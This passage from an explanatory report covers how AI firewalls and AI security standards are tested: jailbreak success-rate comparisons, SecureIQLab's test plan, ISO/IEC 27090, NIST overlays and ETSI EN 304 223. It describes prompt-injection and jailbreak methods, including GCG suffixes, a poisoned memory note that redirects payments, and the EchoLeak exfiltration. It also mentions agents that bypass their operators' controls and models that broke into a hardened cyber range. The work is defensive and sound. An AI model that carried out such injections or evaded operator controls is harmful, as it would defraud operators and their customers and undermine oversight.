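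The plan also covers chatbots and document search better than agents. Only one of the 24 attack scenarios is about excessive agency, and the laboratory excludes firewalls built only for agents. So a high score would be weak evidence that a product could protect the invoice agent. This narrower coverage of agents is reasonable for a first version, provided vendors don't advertise the score as covering everything they sell.

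SecureIQLab publishes only a title and an objective for each scenario and gives details on request, so outsiders can't yet check the scenarios the way Chouldechova and colleagues checked the 160 requests.

### When two success rates can be compared

Even a well-chosen set of attacks can produce misleading comparisons if testers count success differently. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing one drug's two-year survival rate with another's three-year rate.

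Their main example is a study by Huang and colleagues of two ways to jailbreak Llama 2, an open model from Meta. One, called GCG, adds a computed string of characters to a harmful request. The other, Huang and colleagues' own method, leaves the request alone and varies the settings that control how random the model's replies are. They reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

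However, they had collected one reply per request for GCG and 392 for their own method (49 settings with eight replies each), and used a scoring model to pick the most promising of the 392. Even a 1% chance of a harmful reply per try gives a 98% chance of at least one in 392 tries, so the second method could have scored higher just because it had more tries. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that these figures can't show which method is better. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same number of tries.

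They also tested repetition alone by sending Chu's 160 requests to a small version of Llama 2 50 times each, without any jailbreak and with the randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 replies counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in Chu's study had scored 88% on the same model, although with a different judge. Much of the apparent effect of jailbreak techniques in such studies may come from repeated attempts.

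The same confusion affects figures for AI products. Anthropic's measurements for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by nate, put the success rate of prompt injection at about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. Both figures describe the same model, so a vendor that publishes the first would look about fifty times safer than one that publishes the second. *Study Finds Four Major AI Labs Use Incompatible Prompt Injection Metrics*, a news report on a comparison by the technology site VentureBeat, reports that no regulator has yet required a common format. VentureBeat advised security teams to interpret each company's figures separately.

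Scoring errors can also create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that attackers beat exactly half the time, scored by an AI judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured success rates are 46% for the first system and 60% for the second if the judge catches 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The judge misses more successes than it wrongly adds on the first system, and does the reverse on the second.

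Firewalls seem especially prone to this because they handle blocked messages differently. One may return a standard refusal, another may delete part of the answer, and a third may rewrite it. A judge that mistakes a half-deleted answer for a leak would penalise only the second product. The laboratory should therefore measure its judge's error rates separately for each firewall.

### Whether two laboratories agree

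If a second laboratory repeats the method on the same products and gets the same scores, the method is reproducible, but both laboratories could be making the same mistake, such as using harmless requests as attacks. It would be more convincing if the second laboratory wrote its own attacks and still ranked the products in much the same order. Neither comparison seems to have been done for AI firewalls. NSS Labs, a rival laboratory, may provide a second source of results, since it launched its own AI testing initiative in March 2026, according to its *Inside Cybersecurity*.

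Tests of ordinary firewalls suggest what to expect from tests of AI firewalls. Palo Alto Networks advertises perfect scores for protecting workloads and enforcing security policies in SecureIQLab's 2026 test. *InsideCybersecurity*, from the rival laboratory NSS Labs, describes how the laboratory got past firewalls from Palo Alto and Fortinet with evasions, which disguise an attack by changing how it travels over the network. The results are compatible because the laboratories tested different things and probably different versions. But a customer who read only the advertisement would not know about the evasions.

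Small differences may also be due to chance. If one firewall blocks 99 of 100 attacks and another blocks 97, another 100 attacks could easily reverse the order. With 1,000 attacks each, a gap of two percentage points would be about three times its standard error, which rarely happens by chance. A larger test doesn't help when the attacks are too easy. In the prompt-injection results for cloud services, nine products scored 100%, so the test could not rank them, though some may be much better than others.

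### Whether scores predict real incidents

The most useful evidence would be that companies with high-scoring firewalls suffer fewer successful attacks, but this is difficult to show. If 1% of companies with a weak firewall and 0.5% of companies with a strong one had a serious prompt-injection incident each year, a one-year study would need about 4,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. Many companies would not notice or disclose their incidents. Careful companies may also buy better firewalls, so their other precautions could explain why they have fewer incidents.

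Laboratories could instead rebuild past attacks. In mid-2025 researchers disclosed EchoLeak, a prompt injection that could make Microsoft's office assistant send out company data without any action by the user. A laboratory could run a reconstruction of it against pre-disclosure versions of several firewalls and check whether those that stopped it also had the best general scores. This would work only for firewalls that customers install themselves, because a vendor's online service normally runs only the current version. A single incident would prove little, but twenty would start to show whether general scores predict which firewalls stop real attacks.

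Attackers may also avoid the route that the firewall protects. AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), a press release from an Austrian laboratory, begins with the March 2026 breach of Stryker, a maker of medical devices, in which the hackers did not need a sophisticated exploit of an unknown flaw. Similarly, an intruder could log in with a stolen password even if an AI firewall performed exactly as its score suggests.

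### Attackers who adapt

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who study them and adjust. SecureIQLab plans to use manual attacks and long conversations as well as scripts, which should help. Its plan doesn't specify how many hours testers will spend on each firewall or whether they may study how it works first.

Adaptive testing also makes fairness harder to define because, unlike a fixed set of attacks, it sends each firewall different attacks depending on what that firewall blocks. The laboratory can keep the comparison fair by giving the attackers the same resources for each firewall, for example two testers for three days and 5,000 messages. The result is the share of goals they reach within those limits. The testers' skill also affects the result, so they should swap products partway through, or two teams should attack each one.

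### How a test set goes stale

A set of attacks becomes a worse measure of protection once vendors have seen it. Suppose a laboratory publishes 1,000 attacks and a firewall blocks 70% of them. The vendor then trains the firewall on those attacks, and a year later it blocks 99% of them but only 73% of 1,000 new ones. The firewall's score on the published set has risen by 29 points, while its protection has improved by three. The vendor needn't have cheated, since training on known attacks is a normal way to improve a filter.

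A secret set of attacks may stay secret for only one round of testing, because many AI firewalls run as online services and the vendor's logs may record every attack the laboratory sends. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding bad test items. The laboratory could publish each set after using it and write a new one for the next round. Some schemes already renew their tests regularly, including the private standard AIUC-1, which does so every quarter.

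Test sets also go out of date even when vendors do nothing. SecureIQLab based its March plan on OWASP's 2025 list, but excessive agency has since risen from sixth to third in the 2026 edition. Two of the plan's scenarios use labels from an edition older than 2025. Attackers are also improving. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help, even though the UK's AI Security Institute had hardened it and planted no way in. In response, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

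Ahmed Garhy, SecureIQLab's vice-president of engineering, also argues that a platform relying on fixed scripts "will fall behind before results are published" (SecureIQLab, 2026). He was promoting the laboratory's own alternative, in which AI agents write and adapt the attacks during the test. Such a system could keep up with new techniques, but its attacks would change between tests, making scores harder to compare from year to year.

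### What anti-malware testing learned

Antivirus laboratories had the same problem in the 1990s, when they usually scored products against fixed collections of known viruses. The magazine *Virus Bulletin*, for example, gave its VB100 award to products that detected every virus on the WildList, a shared list of viruses in circulation, without raising a false alarm on clean files. Vendors could obtain the same samples, so passing showed that a product was competently maintained but was little evidence that it would detect a virus written the following week.

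Laboratories began to use fresh samples. In one kind of test, they stopped a product's updates and then exposed it to malware that had appeared since. In another, they left the updates on and tested the product against malicious websites discovered within the past few days. Vendors disputed many of these methods, and in 2008 vendors and testers founded AMTSO to agree on rules.

AMTSO's rules mainly govern how testers behave. SecureIQLab had to announce its test publicly, promise to treat all products equally, and disclose its funding and any conflicts of interest. These rules make it harder to rig a test, but they don't establish that the attacks resemble real ones, and SecureIQLab remains solely responsible for the content of its plan. In BriefGlance's *Cloud Firewalls Have a 54-Point Security Gap, Landmark Study Finds*, AMTSO's chief operating officer, John Hawes, says the first question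 to ask when scores vary widely is whether the laboratory applied its method equally to every product. That check would not rule out a method made up entirely of harmless requests.

The move to fresh samples will be harder for AI firewalls. Antivirus laboratories can collect thousands of new malicious files every day from infected machines and hostile websites, but few prompt injections have been recorded so far, so testers have to write most of their own. Prompt injections are also harder to label. A malicious program is usually malicious no matter who opens it, but the text of a prompt injection is harmless when a security analyst pastes it into a chat and asks what it does. SecureIQLab tests this case in one of its false-positive scenarios.

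### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests remain useful because they catch known failures with little effort. A low score is strong evidence against a product, although a high score is only weak evidence in its favour. One of the 12 cloud services scored 35% on attacks that nine others stopped completely, and a company choosing among them could reject it without testing it against an adaptive attacker. Palo Alto and Fortinet repaired their firewalls after NSS Labs got past them, and CyberRatings.org, the ratings organisation for which NSS Labs had run the tests, recommended both once new tests confirmed the repairs. The repairs made their customers safer, even if the next evasion still works.

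A fixed set also lets buyers compare products in the same round, which is what most of them need. Comparing one year with the next is harder. The average overall score in SecureIQLab's test of cloud services rose from 74.51% in one edition to 86.80% in the next, but the laboratory notes that both the group of vendors and the method had changed. The rise could be due to better products, a stronger group of entrants or an easier test.

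A laboratory could separate these explanations by storing a copy of an open-source AI firewall, never updating it, and running each year's new attacks against it. If the frozen copy blocks 80% of the attacks one year and 60% the next, the attacks have become harder, and a commercial product that stays at 80% has improved. Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, an online directory, lists 17 AI firewalls, five of which are open source or have an open-source edition.

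## ISO/IEC 27090: the first international standard on AI security

SecureIQLab had no agreed standard to follow when it wrote its method for testing AI firewalls. ISO and IEC published the first international standard on AI security, ISO/IEC 27090, on 14 October 2026, though people in the field often say that none exists. It describes how attackers compromise AI systems and what organisations can do about it, but it contains no test that a system could pass or fail.

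### What the standard covers

ISO/IEC 27090 covers threats specific to AI systems throughout their life and applies to organisations of any size that develop or use them, according to its entry in the catalogue of Serbia's national standards body (ISS, *ISO/IEC 27090:2026*, 2026). Both the company that built the invoice agent and a customer that runs it could use the standard.

*ISO/IEC 27090*, a page on IsecT's website ISO27001security, outlines the standard's contents. Clause 5 covers applying ordinary information security to AI, clause 6 covers the types of compromise, and clause 7 covers mitigations, including how they affect one another. For example, logging every message helps a company detect attacks, but it also creates a store of private data that an intruder could steal. Three annexes match attacks to the stages of a system's life, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and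 cover federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without pooling their data.

The standard describes at least a dozen threats. Earlier sections covered most of them, such as poisoning, evasion, model theft and prompt injection. The standard also covers membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients' records, this could reveal that someone has cancer. Another threat is output injection, in which the model's answer carries an attack into the next program, for example as a database command.

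The standard covers each threat in about a page, describing what it is, what damage it can do, and how to detect and mitigate it. The invoice agent's testers could use the list to check that they hadn't overlooked a type of attack. But a page leaves little room for the questions they spent most of their time on, such as how many hostile emails to send and how to score the replies.

ISO27001security criticises the standard for concentrating on deliberate attacks by outsiders and largely disregarding accidents, such as design flaws and bugs, and insiders who abuse their access. The standard would be little help if a bug made the invoice agent pay a genuine invoice twice. It is also about harm to the system's owner, so it doesn't cover criminals who use a chatbot to plan attacks on other people. The committee seems to have narrowed the scope on purpose. The 2024 draft covered "security threats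 and failures", according to Genorma's *ISO/IEC CD 27090* (2024), while the published scope has "threats and compromises".

### Why nobody can certify a product against it

Some ISO standards set requirements and others give guidance. ISO/IEC 27001, in the same family as 27090, sets requirements for managing information security, and organisations can be certified against it. ISO/IEC 27002 supports it with detailed guidance on security controls, as ANSI explains. The wording normally shows which kind a standard is, because ISO's drafting rules use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation.

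ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance whose stated objective is to identify recommended measures, so a company can read all of them, adopt two and still have used the standard as intended. A vendor that advertises its agent as "ISO/IEC 27090 certified" is therefore claiming something the standard doesn't provide for. The vendor could honestly say that it followed the guidance, and a buyer should then ask which measures it left out and who checked.

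A buyer can turn guidance into requirements by contract. The invoice company's customers could require it to adopt the standard's measures against prompt injection, or explain in writing why it left any out. An assessor would then have something definite to check. The European standards organisation ETSI already has its own baseline security requirements for AI, which it released as a standard in January 2026, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026).

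### Why it took four years

SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on information security, began work on the standard in 2022 and published it four years later. By then, the attacks that companies worried about had changed.

| Date | The standard | AI and attacks on it |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Work begins | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| March 2024 | Comments on the committee draft close | ChatGPT can already browse the web and run code |
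| April to July 2025 | Germany holds a public enquiry on the next draft | Researchers disclose EchoLeak and show that a web page can mislead Comet's assistant |
| Early 2026 | SC 27 reaches the final draft | NIST asks industry how to secure AI agents |
| October 2026 | ISO and IEC publish the standard | US agencies issue advice on agents that get round their operators' controls |

ISO/IEC's (2026) committee rules explain much of the delay. Committee members are national standards bodies, one per country. A proposal for a new standard normally goes to a 12-week ballot. It needs two-thirds of the votes cast, and in a large committee at least five members must promise to supply experts. The experts write working drafts until they agree on one. National bodies then have 8 to 16 weeks to comment on a committee draft, and the committee must respond to every comment. If they still disagree, it circulates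 another draft. Next, all the national bodies vote on an enquiry draft for 12 weeks. Translation adds eight weeks, according to *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training document from Norway's standards body, Standard Norge. The vote on the final draft takes another eight weeks.

If each stage has one draft, these ballots, comment periods and translations take 48 to 56 weeks in total, about a quarter of four years. Writing the text and settling disagreements must have taken most of the time. The enquiry draft dates from April 2025, more than a year after comments on the committee draft closed on 21 March 2024. The German enquiry ended on 9 July 2025, according to DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 27090* (2025). ISO registered the final draft eight months later, on 12 March 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC FDIS 27090* (2026). Publication took another seven months.

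Disagreements take a long time to settle because the committee has to reach consensus, which ISO and IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. An objector has no veto, but the committee's leaders must hear a sustained objection and try in good faith to resolve it.

ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage, the vote on the final draft, within 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year. Even if work on 27090 started on the last day of 2022, it took more than 38 months to reach that stage, so under the current rules it would have needed the extension. However, preliminary studies don't count towards the limit, and some of the early work may have been preliminary.

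The committee kept up with some of the changes in the field, as the published text covers prompt injection, which was only named in 2022. ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a blog post from June 2026, asks why the standard is still so narrow when people had predicted many of the newer dangers, such as AI-enabled hacking. It also concedes that standardising anything in a field that changes daily is extremely difficult.

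### What is still missing

Assessors still have no agreed international method for red teaming an AI system. Another ISO and IEC subcommittee, SC 42, is working on one as Part 7 of its 42119 series on AI testing. It is supposed to cover definitions and how to choose objectives and attacks, plan and run an assessment, and report the findings. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), the project entered the work programme on 15 April 2025 at stage 20.00, which means experts are still preparing a draft. The catalogue shows no later stage, though it may lag behind the committee. Under the 36-month rule, the project has until April 2028.

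Part 7 will be a Technical Specification, a type of document that committees can publish before they have enough agreement for a full standard. Its planned scope is "guidance" for all types of AI system. It will probably help two laboratories plan and report their work in similar ways, but not ensure that they attack systems equally hard.

Singapore proposed part 8, on testing generative AI, in April 2026. SC 42 discussed it that month at a meeting of more than 250 experts in Singapore. InDiplomacy (2026) describes the proposal as a new international standard, but at ISO it is still a working group's draft, like part 7. Part 8 is more ambitious than part 7 because it would contain requirements as well as guidance. It also builds on part 7, which covers red teaming, so a delay to part 7 could also delay part 8.

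Part 8 covers only systems that take text and return text. The invoice agent reads text but then moves money, so a test of its written answers would miss the failure that matters most. The parts already available are more general. Part 2, published in November 2025, explains how to apply an existing series of software-testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on the system's risks (ISO, 2025). Part 3, on ways to verify and validate AI systems, was still a draft in 2026.

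None of these documents sets a pass mark, and a single figure seems unlikely to suit every product. Suppose each hostile email has a 1% chance of success. For the invoice agent, 100 such emails would cost £2,000 on average if every successful one stole the maximum. In a chatbot that recommends films, the same rate might mean one rude reply. A pass mark also depends on the number of attempts and an agreed set of attacks, so the test method has to be settled first. A standard could perhaps require the vendor to declare its own limit before testing, which would at least stop it from choosing a convenient one afterwards.

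### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can get an ISO certificate for its AI under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. The standard's requirements apply to the company's management system rather than to the AI itself. The company has to assess its risks, assign responsibilities, choose controls and review whether they work.

Suppose the invoice company's risk assessment rated false invoices as a low risk because the agent's instructions limited payments to £2,000. A 42001 auditor would check that the company had done the assessment, approved it and followed up on it. A good auditor might question the reasoning, but wouldn't test the agent with 300 hostile emails. The company could be certified while the payment service still accepted a £5,000 request without a clerk's approval, a flaw the testers rated Critical.

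A management system certificate doesn't become obsolete when a supplier updates the model, because a company with good routines should notice the update and repeat its tests. The certificate may therefore be better evidence than an old test report of how the company will handle the next change.

The certificate also depends on the auditor. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit against 42001, adding to those in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems. ISO (2025) says auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises unusual problems with ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. The British Standards Institution's page for the standard, *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), says it sets specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff because this certification market is new. An auditor can have this knowledge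 without being able to break into an AI agent, so a company that wants both a certificate and a security test may have to hire two firms.

### An audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), the best attempt to measure what such guidance leaves out, predates ISO/IEC 27090. It describes an audit of three frameworks that organisations use for AI: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, and ALTAI, the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI.

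Between May 2023 and May 2024, five researchers independently read each document line by line and recorded a concern wherever following the text as written could weaken security. The regulator's toolkit, for example, suggests that organisations map how data flows through their systems but doesn't require it, and it calls for "appropriate" measures against bias without specifying any. The researchers agreed closely, with scores of 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They then rated each concern by how likely and how severe the harm would be.

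They found 136 concerns and rated 85 of them high or extremely high risk. Four industry experts checked a selection, and the researchers kept each one only if at least three experts supported it. The experts persuaded them to drop a few. One was that the toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer was unenforceable. The experts pointed out that a company could document the consultation.

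The figures for individual frameworks are less reliable than the total. The summary of results lists 78 concerns for ALTAI and 28 for NIST's framework, but the chapter on ALTAI lists 28 for ALTAI, with the same split between high, medium and low risk that the summary shows for NIST. One of them probably has the labels swapped. The abstract reports that 80% of the toolkit's high-risk concerns remain unresolved and that NIST's framework leaves 69.23% of its risks unaddressed. In the summary, however, between 61% and 63% of each framework's concerns are rated high or extremely high. Different cut-offs for "high risk" may explain the difference, but these percentages are a poor basis for ranking the frameworks.

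The researchers assessed documents and didn't attack any AI system, so their figures are judgements and not rates of successful attack. Their method couldn't measure how many problems they had missed, and it treated each framework as an organisation's only protection. They acknowledge that the toolkit and ALTAI weren't designed as security standards. Some of the examples have little to do with security. The chapter on ALTAI cites the algorithm the UK used to predict pupils' exam grades in 2020, which caused an outcry because its results seemed unfair, not because anyone had attacked it.

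Vague instructions and missing detail were among the main causes of the concerns in the audit, so a company shouldn't treat broad guidance as proof of security. The same criticism would probably apply to parts of 27090, because it recommends measures and leaves readers to choose among them.

### NIST's security controls for AI

In the United States, NIST is working on more specific guidance. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security controls that federal agencies use, including least privilege, which limits each user or program to the access it needs. NIST plans to publish control overlays, which select controls from the catalogue and adapt them to a particular use. For the invoice agent, an overlay could spell out what least privilege means for a program that reads strangers' emails and requests payments. An assessor could then check each control, which is hard to do with general advice.

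NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS) lists five planned uses: generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST renamed it to comply with an executive order on terminology.

NIST's overlays are arriving no faster than an ISO standard would at the same stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and aimed to issue the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began that October. In January 2026 it released an annotated outline for predictive AI, which is still the newest document on the project's page. The overlays for agents, which the invoice company needs, have no public draft.

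Some of NIST's other work is further along. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and suggests which outcomes to work on first. In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in which agents bypass their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The practices are voluntary, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, and apply to developers of the most advanced models. American buyers can already use these documents as a reference, but they don't yet give assessors a finished set of AI controls to check.

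### Whether slow standards are worth having

Slow standards have an advantage when many organisations need to agree on terms. Bodies that publish quickly have produced a lot of overlapping advice. In April 2026 several of them, including OWASP, NIST and the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, formed MOSAIC to coordinate their work. In the group's press release, *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (GlobeNewswire, 2026), Rob T. Lee of SANS says that defenders have complained for two years about conflicting guidance. One of MOSAIC's first tasks is to agree on what safety, security and risk mean. A text that national bodies have argued over for four years is more likely to settle such definitions than another document from a single organisation.

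Stability also helps people who write contracts, because a contract that cites the 2026 edition of ISO/IEC 27090 will still refer to the same text in 2029. General descriptions of threats age slowly too. A description of poisoning still applies when the model changes or attackers use a new technique.

Vendors and buyers had to choose something else while they waited for the standard, and they may not switch now. ISO and IEC recognise this danger and instruct committees to cancel a project, or turn it into another kind of document, if it will arrive so late that the market adopts an alternative. The standard may also be slow to change. In 2024 SC 27 put the revision of an older standard, on measuring information security, on a 36-month track. If it put a revision of 27090 on the same track today, the next edition would appear in late 2029.

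I expect the slow process to work better for vocabulary and types of threat than for test methods, because a method that names particular attacks could be obsolete before the final vote.

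## ETSI EN 304 223: testing a system against a new standard

ETSI took just over ten months to turn a British government code into a European standard, EN 304 223, which it adopted on 8 December 2025. By comparison, ISO and IEC took four years to publish ISO/IEC 27090. EN 304 223 consists largely of requirements, so an assessor can check a system against it. However, ETSI doesn't seem to have published the companion document on how to do this, so for now each assessor has to work out the tests.

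### From a British code to a European standard

The standard originated in guidelines that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in November 2023 with the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and other partners. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them, according to *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* by DSIT, the British government's technology department. DSIT turned the guidelines into a draft code with 12 principles and asked for comments in 2024. Its *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 responses, of which 80% supported the overall plan. Support for each principle ranged from 83% to 90%.

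DSIT then added a thirteenth principle, on handling data and models at the end of a system's life. It published the voluntary code in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard (DSIT, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, 2025). ETSI issued its version in April as a technical specification, TS 104 223. To make the specification a European standard, ETSI put it through a three-month approval procedure with national standards bodies from more than 30 countries. Those bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the European standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

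ETSI could move quickly because DSIT had already written the text and consulted on it. The provisions under the first two principles are identical in the specification and the standard, but the status of the references changed. The April specification listed 21 outside publications as necessary for applying it, including ISO/IEC 27001 and a beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The December standard still lists all 21, but conformance no longer depends on them. An assessor could arguably have failed a company for ignoring ISO/IEC 27001 under the April text, but not under the December text.

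DSIT promised to update its code to match ETSI's text, but its web page showed no update as of May 2026.

### The 72 provisions

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) groups its 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions. "Shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, as in ISO's documents. Forty-five provisions use only "shall", 23 use only "should", and four use both.

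| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a requirement | Recommendation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Staff awareness, secure design, threats and risks, human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Development | Assets, infrastructure, supply chain, documentation, testing | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | Communication with users | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | Updates, monitoring | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | Disposal of data and models | 2 | 0 |

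A company could meet all 49 provisions that contain a requirement and ignore the other 23. The standard only recommends using independent security testers, reading logs, and running new tests after a major update, so the company could skip all three. The maintenance phase has the fewest requirements for its size, even though hosted models can change without notice after launch.

The standard also divides the work among several roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, and system operators deploy or maintain it. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it accurate. One company can hold several roles. For the invoice agent, the software company is a developer because it adapts a model, and an operator if it runs the agent on its own servers. A customer that controls the purchase orders and supplier list is a data custodian, and perhaps an operator if it connects the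 agent to its own payment service. Logging is the operator's job, so the software company and its customer could each assume the other does it. The assessor should get both to agree on the roles in writing before testing.

Two other groups, end-users and affected entities, mostly receive information and support. The standard defines affected entities as people and technologies "not directly affected" by an AI system. A supplier whose payment goes to a fraudster is directly affected, so the definition, read literally, excludes it. The drafters probably meant "indirectly affected", or affected without using the system.

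### Turning a provision into a test

Most provisions are only a sentence or two long, so the assessor has to decide what evidence to request, which test to run and what counts as a pass, ideally before seeing the client's files. An assessor who waits may settle on a rule that the client happens to meet.

Some of these decisions are easier than others. In a presentation on security testing, ETSI (2021) separated objective tests, such as checking that a function gives the expected result, from subjective ones, such as penetration testing or judging whether a risk analysis is adequate. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025) helps companies apply the provisions, with examples such as a hospital chatbot and a fraud detection system. But the guide was developed from the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which allows companies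 to meet the provisions in other ways, so an assessor can't fail a company just for departing from the examples.

Suppose the invoice company has finished its repairs and the retest, and now wants an assessment against EN 304 223. The next three subsections each work through one provision, on threat modelling, testing before release and monitoring. The standard doesn't include pass rules, so the ones used here are examples.

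### Threat modelling

Provision 5.1.3-1 requires developers and operators to analyse threats and manage the risks to their systems, and recommends regular reviews that cover attacks specific to AI. Provision 5.1.3-1.1 requires them to address any security risks that arise when a setting is added or updated.

The assessor asks for the current threat model and its earlier versions, a dated list of every configuration change, and a record of who accepted each remaining risk. The assessor first compares the dates of the changes with those of the reviews. Then a tester who hasn't read the threat model spends half a day listing the ways a stranger's text could lead to a payment, and compares that list with the threat model.

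Checking every change is better than checking a sample. Suppose the company made 40 changes in a year and failed to review four of them. A random sample of ten would miss all four about 30% of the time. Reading all 40 would probably take a day.

The company passes if it reviewed every change before the change went live and its threat model covers every route on the tester's list. The provision doesn't specify when the review must happen, so the assessor has to add the requirement that it happen before the change goes live.

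Two competent assessors could disagree about whether a threat model must cover prompt injection. The provision's examples of AI-specific attacks are data poisoning, model inversion (inferring training data from a model's answers) and membership inference. Prompt injection appears only in the standard's introduction. One assessor could pass a threat model that omits it, because the examples are part of a recommendation and don't include it. Another would fail the company, because prompt injection is the main threat to an agent that reads strangers' emails, and a company that omits it has not analysed the threats to its system. The second reading is better because the requirement to analyse threats applies whatever the examples are.

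### Testing before release

Provision 5.2.5-1 requires developers to test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and 5.2.5-2 requires operators to test a system before deploying it. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 recommends independent testers with relevant skills.

The evidence includes the test plan, the full results, the testers' names and experience, and the decision on each weakness found. The assessor also needs proof that the testers attacked the same release that customers use. Proving this is easy for the company's own code but hard for the hosted model. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to publish hashes, as Replicate does, for model components that they make available to others. It is unclear whether a model that customers can only reach over the internet counts as "made available".

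The assessor can also repeat part of the company's test. In the retest, the agent requested a payment to the fraudster in 11 of 300 tries. If that rate is right, 50 new tries should produce about two such requests. There is a 15% chance of getting none, so getting none wouldn't show that the original result was wrong. Eight or more would happen less than once in 1,000 repeats, so the assessor would then suspect that the company had changed the agent or recorded the results badly.

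The provision doesn't set a maximum number of successful attacks. A company that tested its agent, found that every attack worked and released it anyway would still have tested it. So the pass rule can cover only the quality of the test. A reasonable rule for the invoice agent would require testers to have attacked the current release before customers received it, tried every function that can move money, and run each fixed scenario at least 300 times. It would also require the company to have recorded a decision about each weakness.

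Assessors are likely to disagree about whether the company must test its agent again if it switches to a newer language model and changes nothing else. Provision 5.4.1-2 recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again. On one reading, the company can skip the test because this is only a recommendation. On another, the updated agent is a system released to users, so the testing requirement in 5.2.5-1 applies. Provision 5.2.3-3 supports the stricter reading, since it requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models that they intend to use. An assessor who takes the lenient view should at least tell readers which model the old test covered.

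### Monitoring

Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log what the system and its users do, so that they can investigate incidents and fix weaknesses. Provision 5.4.2-2 recommends that they analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches.

The assessor asks for the list of logged events, the rules on who can read or delete logs, and a sample of real entries. Then the testers carry out 20 actions on a test copy of the agent without telling the staff who run it. They might send hostile emails, plant a false note in the agent's memory, change a setting as an administrator and send a forged payment request. A week later, the assessor asks the operator to reconstruct what happened from the logs alone.

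The operator passes if it can identify all 20 actions, with the time, the account, the tool used and the result. The assessor should also report whether anyone noticed the attacks during the week. An operator that noticed nothing can still pass, because the standard only recommends reading the logs.

Assessors could disagree about how long an operator must keep its logs, since the provision gives no period. Suppose a stranger's email plants a note in the agent's memory, the note redirects a payment six weeks later, and the operator deletes its logs after 30 days. The remaining logs would show the payment but not the email that caused it. One assessor would fail the operator because its logs can't support the investigation. Another would pass it because it did log the email, and might add that keeping strangers' messages for months creates a privacy risk. Assessors could reduce this disagreement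 by asking the operator to choose a period and justify it by how long an attack could stay hidden.

### What an assessor can declare without TS 104 216

TS 104 216 is the companion document on conformity assessment. The standard's introduction refers to it as if it already existed, but *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, by the British technology trade association techUK, described it in January 2026 as still in development. In July, *TC SAI*, the page of the ETSI committee responsible, listed four documents under its standards, but not TS 104 216. No published version seems to exist as of early December.

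EN 304 223 states the requirements that conformity assessment needs, so an assessor can still declare that a named release met certain provisions on certain dates, judged by criteria printed in the report. But the assessor can't present those criteria as ETSI's or promise that another firm's "pass" means the same thing.

A certifier could write its own scheme and submit it to an accreditation body. As a precedent, the Age Check Certification Scheme published requirements in September 2026 for assessing services against ISO/IEC 27566-1, a standard for systems that check people's ages. UKAS reviewed the requirements and cleared them as fit for accreditation, according to Biometric Update's *ACCS publishes conformity assessment requirements for age assurance standard*. Certifiers may prefer other texts, though. In October 2026 the British Standards Institution launched a certificate for AI product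 risk management that refers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894, a standard on AI risk, according to Singal (2026), in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

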